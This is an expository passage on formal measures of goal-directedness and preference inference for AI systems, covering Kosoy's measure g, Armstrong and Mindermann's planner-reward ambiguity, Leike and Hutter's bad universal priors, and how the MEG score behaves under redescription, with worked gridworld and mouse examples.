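Kosoy also considers policies that a machine with n internal states can carry out. For a fixed set of observations and actions, a table of the machine's transitions takes on the order of n log n bits, so g cannot grow faster than that. She leaves open whether there are policies whose scores grow even in proportion to n for arbitrarily large n, so it is unclear how large a machine must be before g can reliably distinguish it from a simple device.

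Another obstacle is that calculating g requires a search through all utility functions and all universal machines, as Xu and Rivera observe. They use sparsity instead for this reason. The questions Kosoy left open in 2020 included how hard g is to evaluate for a given policy.

### Are random policies aimless?

The upper limit K(π) is too high to show that random policies have low scores. A policy built from 1,000 coin flips usually has a complexity of about 1,000 bits, so the limit allows a score of about 1,000. Kosoy expects the real score to be close to zero and conjectures that when a program builds policies from coin flips, their average score is at most about the program's length. Xu and Rivera write that random policies receive a score near zero, but Kosoy offers this only as a conjecture.

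There is better support for a variant that Kosoy calls g′. It replaces the complexity of the simplest policy that does at least as well as π with optimization power, log₂(1/p), where p is the total weight of all such policies under a Solomonoff prior over policies. If we draw a policy from the same prior, the chance that it lands in the best fraction 2^(−s) for a fixed goal and machine is at most 2^(−s). To score at least n with a goal and machine that take k bits, the policy has to land in the best 2^(−n−k). The weights 2^(−k) add up to at most 1 over all goals and machines, so the chance of scoring at least n with any of them is at most 2^(−n). For a score of at least 20, that chance is less than one in a million.

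This calculation does not settle the conjecture for g, which is at least as large as g′ up to a constant and may be larger. Many complicated policies could together outweigh the simplest one, which would make optimization power smaller than the simplest policy's complexity. Kosoy asks whether the two scores always agree up to a constant. The close match she described in 2020 between g and optimization power therefore remains unproved for this version.

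### Does a high score identify the goal?

A high g would mean that some goal explains a policy well, but other goals might explain it well too. In 2020 Kosoy conjectured that if a policy is sufficiently intelligent, any two goals that explain it would recommend nearly the same behaviour. She hoped this would answer Stuart Armstrong's argument that behaviour alone cannot reveal preferences. She later wrote that her formal statement of the conjecture was probably false, but that another version might work.

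The 2023 agenda contains a different conjecture, limited to AIXI. If the same policy is AIXI for two computable utility functions, those functions should be *locally equivalent*, meaning that near any history, one is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. Kosoy did not expect such agreement for every system, since there is no standard way to assign a utility function to a rock.

A reader of the agenda raised two possible problems in a comment collected in *All of Frank_R's Comments + Replies*. The first was that squaring a utility function does not move its highest point. Kosoy replied that squaring also changes expected utilities, so it can change which gamble is best. The second was that one could change the utilities of events that the optimal policy never causes. In Go, for example, changing the value of a bizarre position from −1 to −1.01 should not affect the winning strategy.

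Kosoy agreed that this made the conjecture "obviously false". Setting the utility to zero after any action the policy never takes leaves the policy optimal. She suggested several fixes, such as comparing the two functions only on histories the policy can produce, or allowing utilities to depend only on observations.

Another commenter then gave a counterexample to local equivalence for utilities on observations. Let k be the number of times a system sees a certain signal before anything else appears. The utility functions 1 − 2^(−k) and 1 − 3^(−k) both increase with k, and under suitable beliefs, always taking the same action is best for both. But the first function's distance from 1 is 1.5^k times the second's, and this ratio grows without limit. Multiplying one function by a constant and adding another constant therefore cannot turn it into the other near the history where the signal never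 stops.

The policy in this example is very simple, so its g is small, as the commenter acknowledged. A version of the conjecture restricted to policies with infinite scores could still be true, though the commenter suspected it would have the same problem.

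## When does a complexity penalty fail?

A penalty on long descriptions works only if the observer also assumes something about how well the system pursues its goals and fixes the programming language used to measure length. If the system's competence is unknown, the copying reward is again among the shortest explanations of its behaviour. If the observer can choose any language, almost any explanation can be made short.

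### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a policy as the result of a reward and a *planner*, which can be any rule that takes a reward and returns a policy. A perfect planner returns the best policy for whatever reward it receives, while a flawed planner contains the system's biases and blind spots. A reward and planner together explain a policy if the planner returns that policy when given that reward.

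A machine would need to know people's preferences to help them. Human mistakes are often systematic, so a method that assumes people plan perfectly or make mistakes at random will sometimes infer the wrong preferences.

If the planner can be anything, every policy is compatible with every reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and always return that policy. The policy (right, right, stay) is therefore compatible with wanting to be in R, wanting to be in L, or wanting nothing.

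More data would not resolve the ambiguity, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows what the system would do in every situation. Changing the board can often distinguish two rewards that recommend the same moves on the original board, but this observer would learn nothing new from it. The obvious remedy is to prefer the planner-reward pair with the shortest description.

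### Three short explanations of any policy

That remedy fails because three contrived pairs are always among the shortest. For the shuttle, (right, left, left), they are as follows.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies |
|---|---|---|
| Returns the shuttle, whatever the reward | 0 for every move | The system follows a routine and wants nothing |
| Greedy: takes the move with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each of the shuttle's moves, 0 for others | The system wants to make exactly these moves |
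| Anti-greedy: takes the move with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each of the shuttle's moves, 0 for others | The system wants to avoid these moves and always fails |

The proof that such pairs are short has two steps. Running the planner of any pair on its reward produces the policy, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. And a few extra instructions turn a program for the policy into any of the three pairs in the table. If a and b are the lengths of the extra instructions in the two steps, then

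K(contrived pair) ≤ K(π) + b ≤ K(any pair that explains π) + a + b.

The maze example shows why the copying reward now adds so little complexity. When the observer didn't count the planner's description, the natural explanation took only the 8 bits needed to specify the goal cell. Counting the planner, at the 50 bits assumed earlier, brings the total to 58 bits. A copying reward can contain that same planner and goal, and give 1 for whichever move they recommend. If the greedy planner and the copying instruction add 10 bits, this contrived explanation takes 68 bits. It also makes the same predictions as the natural explanation in every new maze, so further tests cannot distinguish them.

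Penalizing running time as well as program length changes little. The planner that ignores its reward takes no longer to run than the policy. A greedy planner runs the policy once for each available move to compare their rewards. With four moves, this quadruples the running time, which adds only 2 bits if the penalty uses the logarithm of time. Armstrong and Mindermann avoid even this increase with a planner that reads the reward's program, detects that it copies a policy, and runs that policy once.

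Limiting the length of only the planner or only the reward also fails, because the first pair in the table has the simplest possible reward and the other two have very simple planners. Some people suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex. That excludes all three pairs, but an observer can get around it by dividing the states into two groups and using the first pair's method in one and the second pair's in the other.

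### Reversing both signs

Even if an observer excludes the contrived pairs by hand, every natural explanation has an opposite that is nearly as short. If a planner and a reward explain a policy, so do the negative of that reward and a planner that flips the sign of its input before planning, because the two changes cancel. A system that walks to R may want to be in R and plan well, or it may want to stay out of R and plan as badly as possible.

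The extra instructions for the two sign changes might take 10 bits. Armstrong and Mindermann count two pairs as comparable if their lengths differ by no more than a small constant. A Bayesian who halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit would still favour the natural pair by about 1,000 to 1, but those odds come entirely from the choice of language. In a language whose basic instruction is to minimise, the reversed pair could be shorter. No observation would correct the odds, because both pairs predict the same behaviour.

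### Is the natural explanation longer than the contrived ones?

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that any reasonable account of a human being is longer than the contrived pairs, because it would have to specify how far people fall short of their own goals in every situation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The account would have to include the size of each such effect. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them, which suggests that behaviour does not fully determine the account.

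These arguments show that a reasonable account would be long, but the conjecture requires it to be longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If people act by running a biased planner on a reward, that pair might be the shortest program. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer because they contain it, as in the maze, where the natural pair took 58 bits and the contrived one 68. But a brain may not divide neatly into a planner and a reward, so the conjecture remains open. The sign reversal works whether or not the conjecture is true.

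Someone who wants to know a person's preferences needs the right split, but a physicist who wants to predict what will happen can use any split of the universe's history into initial conditions and laws, because they all give the same predictions. The argument therefore doesn't imply that simplicity is useless in physics, a conclusion few people would accept. It may seem to, because someone could choose initial conditions that list every event and laws that do nothing.

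### What this means for a measure

The result is serious for a machine that is meant to help a person. *Regret* is the difference between the best achievable total reward and the total that a policy earns. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and others, which shows that for any policy the machine follows, some reward function makes its regret at least half the maximum possible. The machine cannot rule out that reward function, because every reward function is compatible with the person's behaviour.

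Measuring goal-directedness is easier, since it requires determining how strongly a system pursues something but may not require identifying what it pursues. Reversing both signs doesn't matter if the two explanations get the same score. For example, MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues, gives the same score to a mouse that always runs from the cheese and one that always reaches it.

The contrived pairs are a more serious problem. For both the shuttle and (right, right, stay), one pair puts the whole policy into the planner and leaves no goal, while another of nearly the same length puts the whole policy into the reward. So if the planner is free to vary, the length of a system's goal can be anything from almost zero to the length of its policy, and a score based on that length would have no definite value.

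### The price of fixing the planner

Published measures avoid this by fixing the planner in advance. MEG, for example, assumes the most random policy at each level of success. The observer then cannot encode the policy in the planner, and the remaining problem is how to restrict or penalise the rewards.

Kosoy's measure g doesn't name a planner, but it assumes that a goal-directed system does well by the standards of its goal. A goal earns credit only if every policy that does as well as the system's is much more complex than the goal. This excludes all three contrived pairs:

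- If the reward is zero everywhere, the simplest policy of all does as well as the system's.
- If the reward copies the policy, the goal is about as long as the policy.
- If the copying reward is negated, the system's policy is the worst possible, so every other policy does at least as well.

The same reasoning excludes the reversed form of an ordinary goal. Many very simple policies avoid a cell better than a system that heads straight for it. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy rejects Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion, though her alternative depends on open conjectures. She also points out a difficulty in building a machine that pursues a person's goals better than the person does. Behaviour identifies a goal most precisely when the score is very high, but someone who scores that high is already close to optimal and needs little help. At lower scores, errors about the goal could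 cancel out the benefit of better planning.

All these measures depend on an assumption about competence that behaviour cannot confirm. A mouse that always goes left scores 0 for the cheese under MEG, which assumes that a mouse pursuing the cheese would make mistakes equally often on both sides. But a mouse that wanted the cheese and had an unbreakable habit of turning left would move the same way. The language model that kept picking up useless keys in the experiments by Arghal and colleagues is similarly ambiguous. It may have valued keys for their own sake, or it may have wanted only to reach the goal and overestimated how much a key would help.

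Armstrong and Mindermann give an example from poker. Alice holds a full house, and Bob has been betting very confidently, though only one unlikely hand would beat hers. She calls. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that she will probably lose. These two rewards are exact opposites, but either one explains the call. Reading her algorithm could show which reward she has, if the observer can tell what its internal variables stand for. Watching her play other hands would help in practice, but only because people already share assumptions about what others want and how they reason. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and the planner in a measure of goal-directedness is one of them.

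### A language that makes every policy optimal

The choice of language matters most when an observer uses it to assign beliefs to the system. A *universal mixture* averages over all computable environments, usually giving more weight to those with shorter programs. AIXI uses one such mixture, Solomonoff's prior. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter (2015) construct two languages that make AIXI behave absurdly.

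Under the *indifference prior*, every policy is optimal. Suppose a system chooses left or right at each of two steps and does not care what happens later. In the modified language, every program begins with a two-bit key, with one bit for each step. A 1 swaps left and right at that step, and a 0 leaves the choice alone. The rest of the program then runs on the resulting choices. The four possible keys have equal weight, so whichever two moves the system picks, the environment receives each of the four possible pairs of moves with equal weight. The system's choices therefore cannot change what it expects to happen, so all policies do equally well.

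The same construction works for any fixed number of steps m, with a key of m bits. It fails if the system's goal depends on later steps, because the key has no bits left for them.

Under the *dogmatic prior*, any computable policy π that the observer chooses becomes uniquely optimal, as long as its expected future reward is not too low. The prior combines an ordinary universal mixture, weighted ε/2 for some small ε, with a second environment, weighted 1/2. The second environment behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture while the system follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first deviation.

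While the system follows π, both environments make the same predictions, so it learns nothing about which one it is in. The relative weight of the second environment therefore stays at 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.01, the system always assigns a probability of about 99% to disaster if it deviates. If values are scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected value of deviating is at most 0.01/1.01, or just under 0.01. Following π is strictly better if its expected value is above 0.01.

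This is the same case as the system that shuttles because it fears a pit, except that the fear is built into the programming language. If the observer sets the beliefs to this mixture, even a short goal such as "collect reward" can make an arbitrary, patternless policy strictly optimal. Any policy that does as well must make the same choices, so a measure that penalized only the goal's complexity would count nearly all of the policy's own complexity as goal-directedness.

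The threat works only if the system can fall into a permanent trap and values future rewards. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI still succeeds at predicting sequences if it maximizes only its next reward. They also note that a Bayesian agent eventually does as well as possible if it considers only MDPs in which every mistake can be undone and looks further and further ahead. Most gridworld tests avoid the problem by assuming that the system already knows the map.

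### What happens to Legg-Hutter intelligence

The dogmatic prior also undermines *Legg-Hutter intelligence*, a well-known measure that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007. This measure is a policy's expected reward under a universal mixture, on a scale from 0 to 1. It supplies the rewards, so it measures general competence and does not search for a goal. AIXI gets the highest possible score if it uses the same mixture as the measure.

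Leike and Hutter prove that the ranking can be almost anything if the mixtures differ:

- An AIXI built with a suitable dogmatic prior scores arbitrarily close to the minimum on the original scale.
- For any given AIXI, another scale puts it below ε, while some other policy scores at least 1 − ε.
- For any computable policy, including one that does nothing, some scale puts it within ε of the maximum.

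The second result needs only one extra environment, which gives a reward of 0 forever if the system's first action is the one AIXI would take, and 1 forever otherwise. If this environment has 99.9% of the weight, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and any policy with a different first action scores at least 0.999.

AIXI can do worse than chance at a simple task. Suppose it earns 1 for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly and 0 for each error, and its prior is dogmatic about a policy that gets only every third bit right. AIXI will follow that policy, although random guessing would be right half the time.

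### Languages differ only by a constant

The standard reply is that the choice of language hardly matters for description length. A program written in one language can run in another if it is packaged with a translator, and the same translator works for every program. An object's Kolmogorov complexities in two languages therefore never differ by more than the length of a translator.

The constant for translating between two languages can still be large. Leike and Hutter bound the length of the translators for their languages. A dogmatic language with ε = 0.01 needs only about 7 extra bits to run ordinary programs, but a translator in the other direction has to contain the policy π, so it can be arbitrarily long. Its length is constant only in that it doesn't depend on the program being translated.

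The same trick works on the earlier 40-step runs. We choose one patternless list of 40 moves, let the one-bit program "0" stand for the reward for copying it, and put a "1" in front of every ordinary program. The savings over random moves, in bits, are as follows.

| Behaviour | Ordinary language | Language with the list built in |
|---|---|---|
| 40 best moves towards a goal | 72 | 71 |
| Left and right in turn, 40 moves | 65 | 64 |
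| The chosen patternless list | 0 | 79 |

The contrived reward now scores better than the real goal, although a translator from this language to the ordinary one is only slightly longer than the 80-bit list. An observer could exclude the new language by requiring short translators in both directions, but their length must be measured in some reference language. As Leike and Hutter observe, this only moves the problem to the choice of that language. They describe Markus Müller's 2010 attempt to do without a reference language. He looked for a stable distribution over languages based on how easily each can simulate the others, and found that none exists.

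A complexity penalty is more reliable when the language is fixed before anyone sees the behaviour. Every language has the same limited number of short programs, so in any language chosen beforehand, very few patternless sequences have a reward that makes their description much shorter. The list in the table succeeds only because someone built it into the language.

This protection does not extend to real goals. A language chosen in good faith might have no convenient way to describe a cell in a maze. If it needs a 300-bit translator (about 38 characters of ordinary text), naming the goal takes 308 bits instead of 8, which turns the 72-bit saving into a 228-bit loss.

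### When a constant is good enough

A fixed penalty matters less as evidence accumulates. If the system reaches the same numbered cell in several mazes, the goal predicts another 80 bits of behaviour in each run, while the observer counts the translator's length only once. The net saving is 12 bits after four mazes and 1,292 bits after 20, compared with 1,592 after 20 without the translator. With random action as the baseline, enough varied tests can therefore outweigh the penalty from an awkward language, but a system that repeats a short routine would also score well on them.

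The shortest program is a stricter baseline, and it cancels some of the effects of the choice of language. In the language with the built-in list, the copying reward is very short, but if a few instructions can turn it into a program for the policy, that program is very short too. The list therefore still gets almost no credit. But real goals also get little credit, at most 50 bits in the maze example.

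Kosoy's measure uses this stricter baseline. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* states that changing the language changes g by at most a constant. This is because g is one complexity minus another, and each can shift by at most the length of a translator between the languages. If the translators are 300 bits long in each direction, g can change by up to 600 bits. The guarantee also covers the beliefs, because g includes a penalty for the complexity of the machine that generates them. Kosoy acknowledges that a simpler variant, in which one language fixes the beliefs in advance, loses the guarantee.

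The guarantee is enough when scores are infinite or can grow without limit. AIXI's score is infinite in every language because no finite shift can change that. Large finite scores are also fairly safe. In the lock example, a 300-bit code saved about 200 bits, so a 10,000-bit code would save about 9,900. If the version of g that counts computation has a similar guarantee, a shift of 600 bits would hardly affect the conclusion.

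The theorem's guarantee is too weak for a gridworld. In a maze of 256 cells, a goal could save at most about 60 bits even with computation counted, but changing the language could shift a score by 600 bits, about ten times the largest possible score. Two policies' scores could also shift in opposite directions, so the theorem guarantees that their order stays the same only if the gap between them exceeds 1,200 bits. Two sensible languages may well agree much more closely than these worst cases, but the theorem does not show that they will. A researcher who reports a score of 50 bits therefore also has to report the language and check whether the result holds in others.

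## Can the candidate goals be chosen independently of the observer?

The observer chooses the target variables, the list of goals and the baseline, as well as the programming language. Some researchers conclude from this that a goal-directedness score cannot be an objective fact about the system.

### Agency relative to a frame

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that whether a system is an agent depends on several choices, which together form a *reference frame*. The paper defines an agent as something that has a boundary, originates its own actions, pursues a goal and adapts its outputs to its inputs. Each condition requires a choice. In an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, the boundary of a person holding a stick may include or exclude the stick, depending on the activity.

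Abel and colleagues argue that some trivial goal fits any system. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. An observer can credit a broken thermostat, stuck at 20°C, with the goal of keeping the room at 20°C, and a rock with the goal of rolling downhill or of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer therefore needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from meaningless ones, such as Occam's razor, maximum entropy or Dennett's test of usefulness. Abel and colleagues regard the choice of principle as arbitrary, and conclude that whether a system has a goal depends on the frame.

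This argument shows that an observer needs a principle, but it doesn't show that all principles are equally good. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal proof and that it is unclear how to choose a frame. Requiring a goal to improve predictions already rules out two of their examples. A zero reward doesn't improve any prediction, and a rock on a slope can only roll, so giving it a goal doesn't improve the prediction that it will.

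The thermostat is a harder case. Suppose it has ten settings, each producing a different room temperature, and users ask for all ten equally often. The broken thermostat provides the requested temperature one time in ten, just as random settings would, so it scores 0 for that goal under MEG, the measure by MacDermott and colleagues. If the target is the room temperature alone, the same thermostat scores ln 10 ≈ 2.3 nats, the maximum. Both scores are correct, and MEG's definition does not determine which target to use.

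### The absent cheese, the stone and the black hole

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a score shows only how well a formal model fits a system, and they support this view with variations on the mouse example.

In one variation, the grid contains no cheese. Every strategy is then equally good at obtaining cheese, so wandering at random looks the same as pursuing it. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that, without further qualification, the definition makes any agent goal-directed towards anything outside its influence. MEG gives the opposite result, because a system scores zero for any goal it cannot affect. Rajcic and Søgaard reply in a footnote that zero is also the highest score any behaviour can get in this grid, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed towards the cheese. But this equality means only that the goal predicts none of them better than chance.

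The score of zero doesn't show whether the mouse would go for cheese if there were any. The obvious way to find out is to put some in the grid.

Another variation replaces the mouse with a stone that cannot move. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that MEG may already cover this case, because it gives a score of zero for goals a system cannot affect. If staying put is the stone's only option, its score cannot exceed ln 1 = 0. But the observer decides what the options are. Someone could push the stone into any of the four neighbouring cells, so an observer might treat its next position as a decision with five possible values. The stone always stays where it is, so with its position as the target it scores the maximum, ln 5 = 1.61, which makes it much like Dennett's lectern. If there is cheese in one of the neighbouring cells, the stone also scores ln 5 − ln 4 = 0.22 for the cheese, because it misses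 the cheese more reliably than random movement would. The stone therefore scores zero only if the observer excludes movements that it cannot make by itself.

In the last variation, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes. Rajcic and Søgaard say that MEG's zero-influence result may or may not apply, depending on what "affecting" the utility means. The result concerns the arrows in the causal diagram, and a diagram could well contain an arrow from the mouse's move to its final position. But under its definition, MEG is zero with or without that arrow, because all policies have the same expected utility. The most random policy with that utility chooses actions uniformly at random, which is also the baseline. The score becomes positive only if the observer adds a target that the mouse can affect, such as the side from which it enters the hole.

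The score by Everitt and colleagues, which compares what a system achieves with what its abilities allow, handles such cases worse, though Rajcic and Søgaard suggest it might handle them better. With no cheese, or with a black hole, the achieved, random and attainable results are all equal, so the formula gives 0/0.

They also describe two mice that look for the same cheese and react to each other. Modelling both as decision makers soon becomes computationally intractable. An observer who wants a score for only one mouse can treat the other's policy as part of the environment, but the score then holds only when the other mouse follows that policy.

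### How finely to specify a goal

Rajcic and Søgaard's problem of granularity is more serious. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheddar may want that piece, any cheddar, any cheese or any food, and may want it now or later.

MEG can distinguish two versions of a goal when they predict different behaviour. Suppose the mouse sees three exits, one leading to cheddar, one to brie and one to nothing. The scores, in nats, are as follows.

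| Mouse | Goal: any cheese | Goal: cheddar |
|---|---|---|
| Always takes the cheddar | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Takes cheddar or brie equally often | 0.41 | 0.06 |

The narrower goal better explains the first mouse's behavior, and the broader goal better explains the second's. Without the brie exit, a mouse that always took the cheddar would score 0.69 for both goals, and more trials would not distinguish between them.

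An experimenter can therefore test any two versions of a goal by finding a situation in which they call for different actions. There will always be further versions to test, so Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment fully specifies what the mouse wants. Some versions, though, may never call for different actions. McGregor and colleagues give the example of believing that a jar holds seven biscuits and believing that the square of the number of biscuits is 49. A person can hold one belief without the other, although both describe the same state of the jar. Their framework cannot tell such beliefs apart because it attributes beliefs based only on whether they are consistent with the system's behaviour, not on how the system represents them.

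### A fact about the system and the variables

Someone who accepts all these examples can still hold that the scores are objective, because two observers who agree on the decision, the targets and the environment will calculate the same score for the mouse. *The Veto Variable* (2026) gives this answer to the worry that attributing goals is mere interpretation, arguing that the measure makes the interpretation explicit. It adds that a high score shows that the behaviour fits some objective, but not that this objective is the agent's own. Dennett took a similar view of belief.

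Rajcic and Søgaard are still willing to treat the measures as useful tools if researchers apply them in suitable settings and state their assumptions. How to choose the variables remains in dispute. The framework of McGregor and colleagues doesn't resolve this because it cannot rank interpretations. They consider the variety of possible interpretations a strength of their approach.

The term "reference frame" suggests a comparison with physics that is only partly apt. A passenger walking forward through a train may have a speed of 5 km/h relative to the train and 105 km/h relative to the ground. Neither figure is subjective, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one into the other. MEG scores for different candidate goals cannot be converted in this way. A mouse that scores 0 for the cheese may score 0.69 for its own position if it always goes left, or 0 if it moves at random.

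### Redescriptions that change nothing

Some differences in how a system is described have no bearing on its goals. Recording a distance in feet instead of metres does not change what a mouse is doing, so it should not change the mouse's goal-directedness score. Anyone can test a measure by changing only the description and checking whether the score stays the same.

Rescaling the utility is the easiest case, and it changes neither MEG nor the score by Everitt and colleagues. Suppose a mouse gets the cheese 80% of the time but could always get it. If cheese is worth 1 and no cheese is worth 0, the baseline is 0.5 and the mouse's score on the second measure is (0.8 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.6. If the values are 100 and −100 instead, the baseline is 0 and the score is (60 − 0)/(100 − 0), which is also 0.6.

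Splitting a state causes more trouble. Suppose a lamp in M, the middle cell of the three-cell world, flickers at random, and the observer starts recording "M with the lamp on" and "M with the lamp off" as separate states. The system ignores the lamp and still goes to R and stays there. In the earlier comparison between 12 deterministic devices and three goals, the odds were 4 to 1 in favour of a goal. There are now 36 devices, so the odds rise to 12 to 1 once the observer has seen the system act in both versions of M. With ten versions of M, they would be about 79,000 to 1. Some increase is defensible, since the goal of being in R predicted that the lamp would make no difference and most of the devices did not. But an observer could produce as much evidence for a goal as they liked by recording more irrelevant details.

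Counting nonzero rewards also fails this test, because a reward for being in M now has two nonzero entries instead of one. MEG passes if the utility function is known. The lamp does not affect the value of any action, so the predictions are the same in both versions of M, and the average of their scores equals the original score. The version of MEG that searches over all utilities of the targets passes only if the lamp is not a target. A mouse that goes left when the lamp is on and right when it is off scores 0 if its position is the only target, but 0.69 if the lamp is also a target.

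### Two buttons for one move

MEG fails when the observer duplicates an action. Suppose the mouse moves by pressing buttons, and it gets a second "left" button that does exactly what the first one does. The mouse still always reaches the cheese, which is equally likely to be on either side. There are now three actions, so the baseline gives each a probability of 1/3. The best prediction gives the right button a probability of 1 when the cheese is on the right, and each left button a probability of 1/2 when it is on the left:

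- With the cheese on the left, the score is ln(1/2) − ln(1/3) = 0.41.
- With the cheese on the right, the score is ln 1 − ln(1/3) = 1.10.
- The average is 0.75, compared with 0.69 before.

How the mouse divides its presses between the two left buttons makes no difference. The score rises only because the uniform baseline now goes left two times in three. This lowers the score for reaching cheese on the left but raises the score for reaching cheese on the right by more. With 100 left buttons, the overall score would be 2.31. Dividing by the maximum possible score does not solve the problem, because with two left buttons the maximum rises to ln 3 and the ratio falls from 1 to 0.68.

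A physical button is a small change to the world, but an observer could achieve the same effect by distinguishing leftward steps that begin with the left paw from those that begin with the right paw.

The duplicate left button also changes the assumed pursuer's behavior. Suppose a mouse reaches the cheese 80% of the time, whichever side the cheese is on. Without the duplicate, the best prediction matches this rate on both sides. With it, the best prediction is about 90% when the cheese is on the left and 70% when it is on the right, and the score rises from 0.19 to 0.21.

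### Could another baseline prevent this?

One possibility is to count the results of actions instead of the actions themselves. *Action Redundancy in Reinforcement Learning* (Baram, Tennenholtz and Mannor, 2021) proposes this for training AI systems, which developers often reward for keeping their actions varied. When several actions lead to the same next state, the paper measures the variety of next states instead. For the mouse, a baseline that is uniform over the two resulting positions restores the score of 0.69. But this works only if both buttons lead to the same state. If the state records the last button pressed, as the enlarged states recorded the last move, the two buttons count as different again.

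Many real options are similar without being identical. In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested how people choose between routes around an obstacle. With one good route on each side, 47.5% of participants chose the left. When other participants were given two more routes on the right, similar to the first, 41% still chose the left. The standard formula, which MEG also uses for a single decision, predicted only 23% because it treated the four good routes as separate options. Bobu and colleagues therefore give an option less weight the more it resembles others. Their model predicted 47.5%, which did not differ significantly from the observed 41%. The model depends on which features are used to compare routes and how quickly similarity fades with distance. The researchers set the distance scale automatically from a sample of routes, but they had to choose the features.

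The baseline can also be the system's own average behaviour. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices*, Matějka and McKay study a person who must spend effort to learn about the available options. The probability that this person chooses an option is proportional to how often they choose it overall, multiplied by an exponential function of its payoff. Matějka and McKay prove that such a person treats duplicate options as one, which answers an objection by the economist Gérard Debreu to the standard formula. If a traveller chooses a bus and a train equally often, adding a second bus of another colour should not reduce the train's share from a half to a third. *Mutual-Information Regularization in Markov Decision Processes and Actor-Critic Learning* (2019) uses the same idea to train AI systems, replacing the fixed uniform distribution with the policy's average action frequencies.

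The table applies these baselines to the mouse, with the assumed pursuer adjusted to match. The scores are in nats.

| Mouse | Uniform, one left button | Uniform, two left buttons | Uniform over positions, two left buttons | Own frequencies, two left buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always reaches the cheese | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Reaches the cheese 80% of the time | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
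| Always reaches the cheese, which is on the left nine times in ten | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.33 |
| Always goes left, with the cheese there nine times in ten | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0 |

Using the mouse's own frequencies as the baseline removes the effect of the second button in every row. It also usefully gives a score of 0 to a mouse that always goes left, whatever the targets are, because the mouse's average behaviour already predicts every move. But if the cheese is always on the left, a mouse that wants only the cheese also scores 0. Only behaviour that varies with the circumstances can score above 0, so the score depends on how often the experimenter moves the cheese.

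No baseline could stay the same under every redescription. In *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, Halpern and Koller consider an object we know nothing about. If "colourful" is a basic term, maximum entropy gives the object a probability of 1/2 of being colourful. If "colourful" means red, blue or green, and each of these may be true or false, seven of the eight combinations count as colourful, so the probability becomes 7/8. They prove that a method whose conclusions never depend on the description can do little more than draw logical consequences from facts stated without probabilities. If we know only that the mouse will go left or right, such a method gives no probability for either, so it provides no baseline.

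Halpern and Koller recommend a compromise in which a method's conclusions have to stay the same only under a limited class of redescriptions. That class includes replacing "colourful" with "red, blue or green", but not replacing "red" with "sparrow". A reasonable minimum for a measure of goal-directedness is that the score doesn't change when an action is duplicated with exactly the same effects. The observer still has to say which effects count, but can do so before seeing the behaviour.

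### Predicting unseen behaviour

A candidate goal that survives redescription may still be only a record of what the system did. To test this, the observer can fit the goal to some of the behaviour and check how well it predicts the rest.

A policy-copying reward fitted only to the observed moves fails this test, as it did when the observer had to predict the system's move at R, but one built from the full policy passes trivially because the observer already knows the moves being tested. The result therefore depends on how the observer arrived at the reward, which cannot be determined from the reward function alone. In a gridworld where the researcher knows the whole policy, someone has to hide part of it until the candidate goals are fixed.

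Testing the system in new mazes rules out a copying reward that lists moves, but not one that contains the system's own program. But an observer who has that program could run it and would not need the reward.

Regular routines also pass the test. An observer who has watched a system alternate between left and right for 20 steps can predict the next 20, whether or not the system is pursuing anything. To tell a routine from a goal, the experimenter has to create a situation where the two lead to different actions, for example by blocking the usual path or moving the target.

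Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 result by Amin and Singh that an experimenter who can design new environments can in principle identify an agent's goal. The result assumes that the agent acts optimally and generalises perfectly to each new environment, which Arghal and colleagues think is unlikely to be true of agents built on language models. They also cite work by Bellot and others showing that differences between a system's internal picture of the world and the real environment limit what an observer can infer about its goals from its behaviour.
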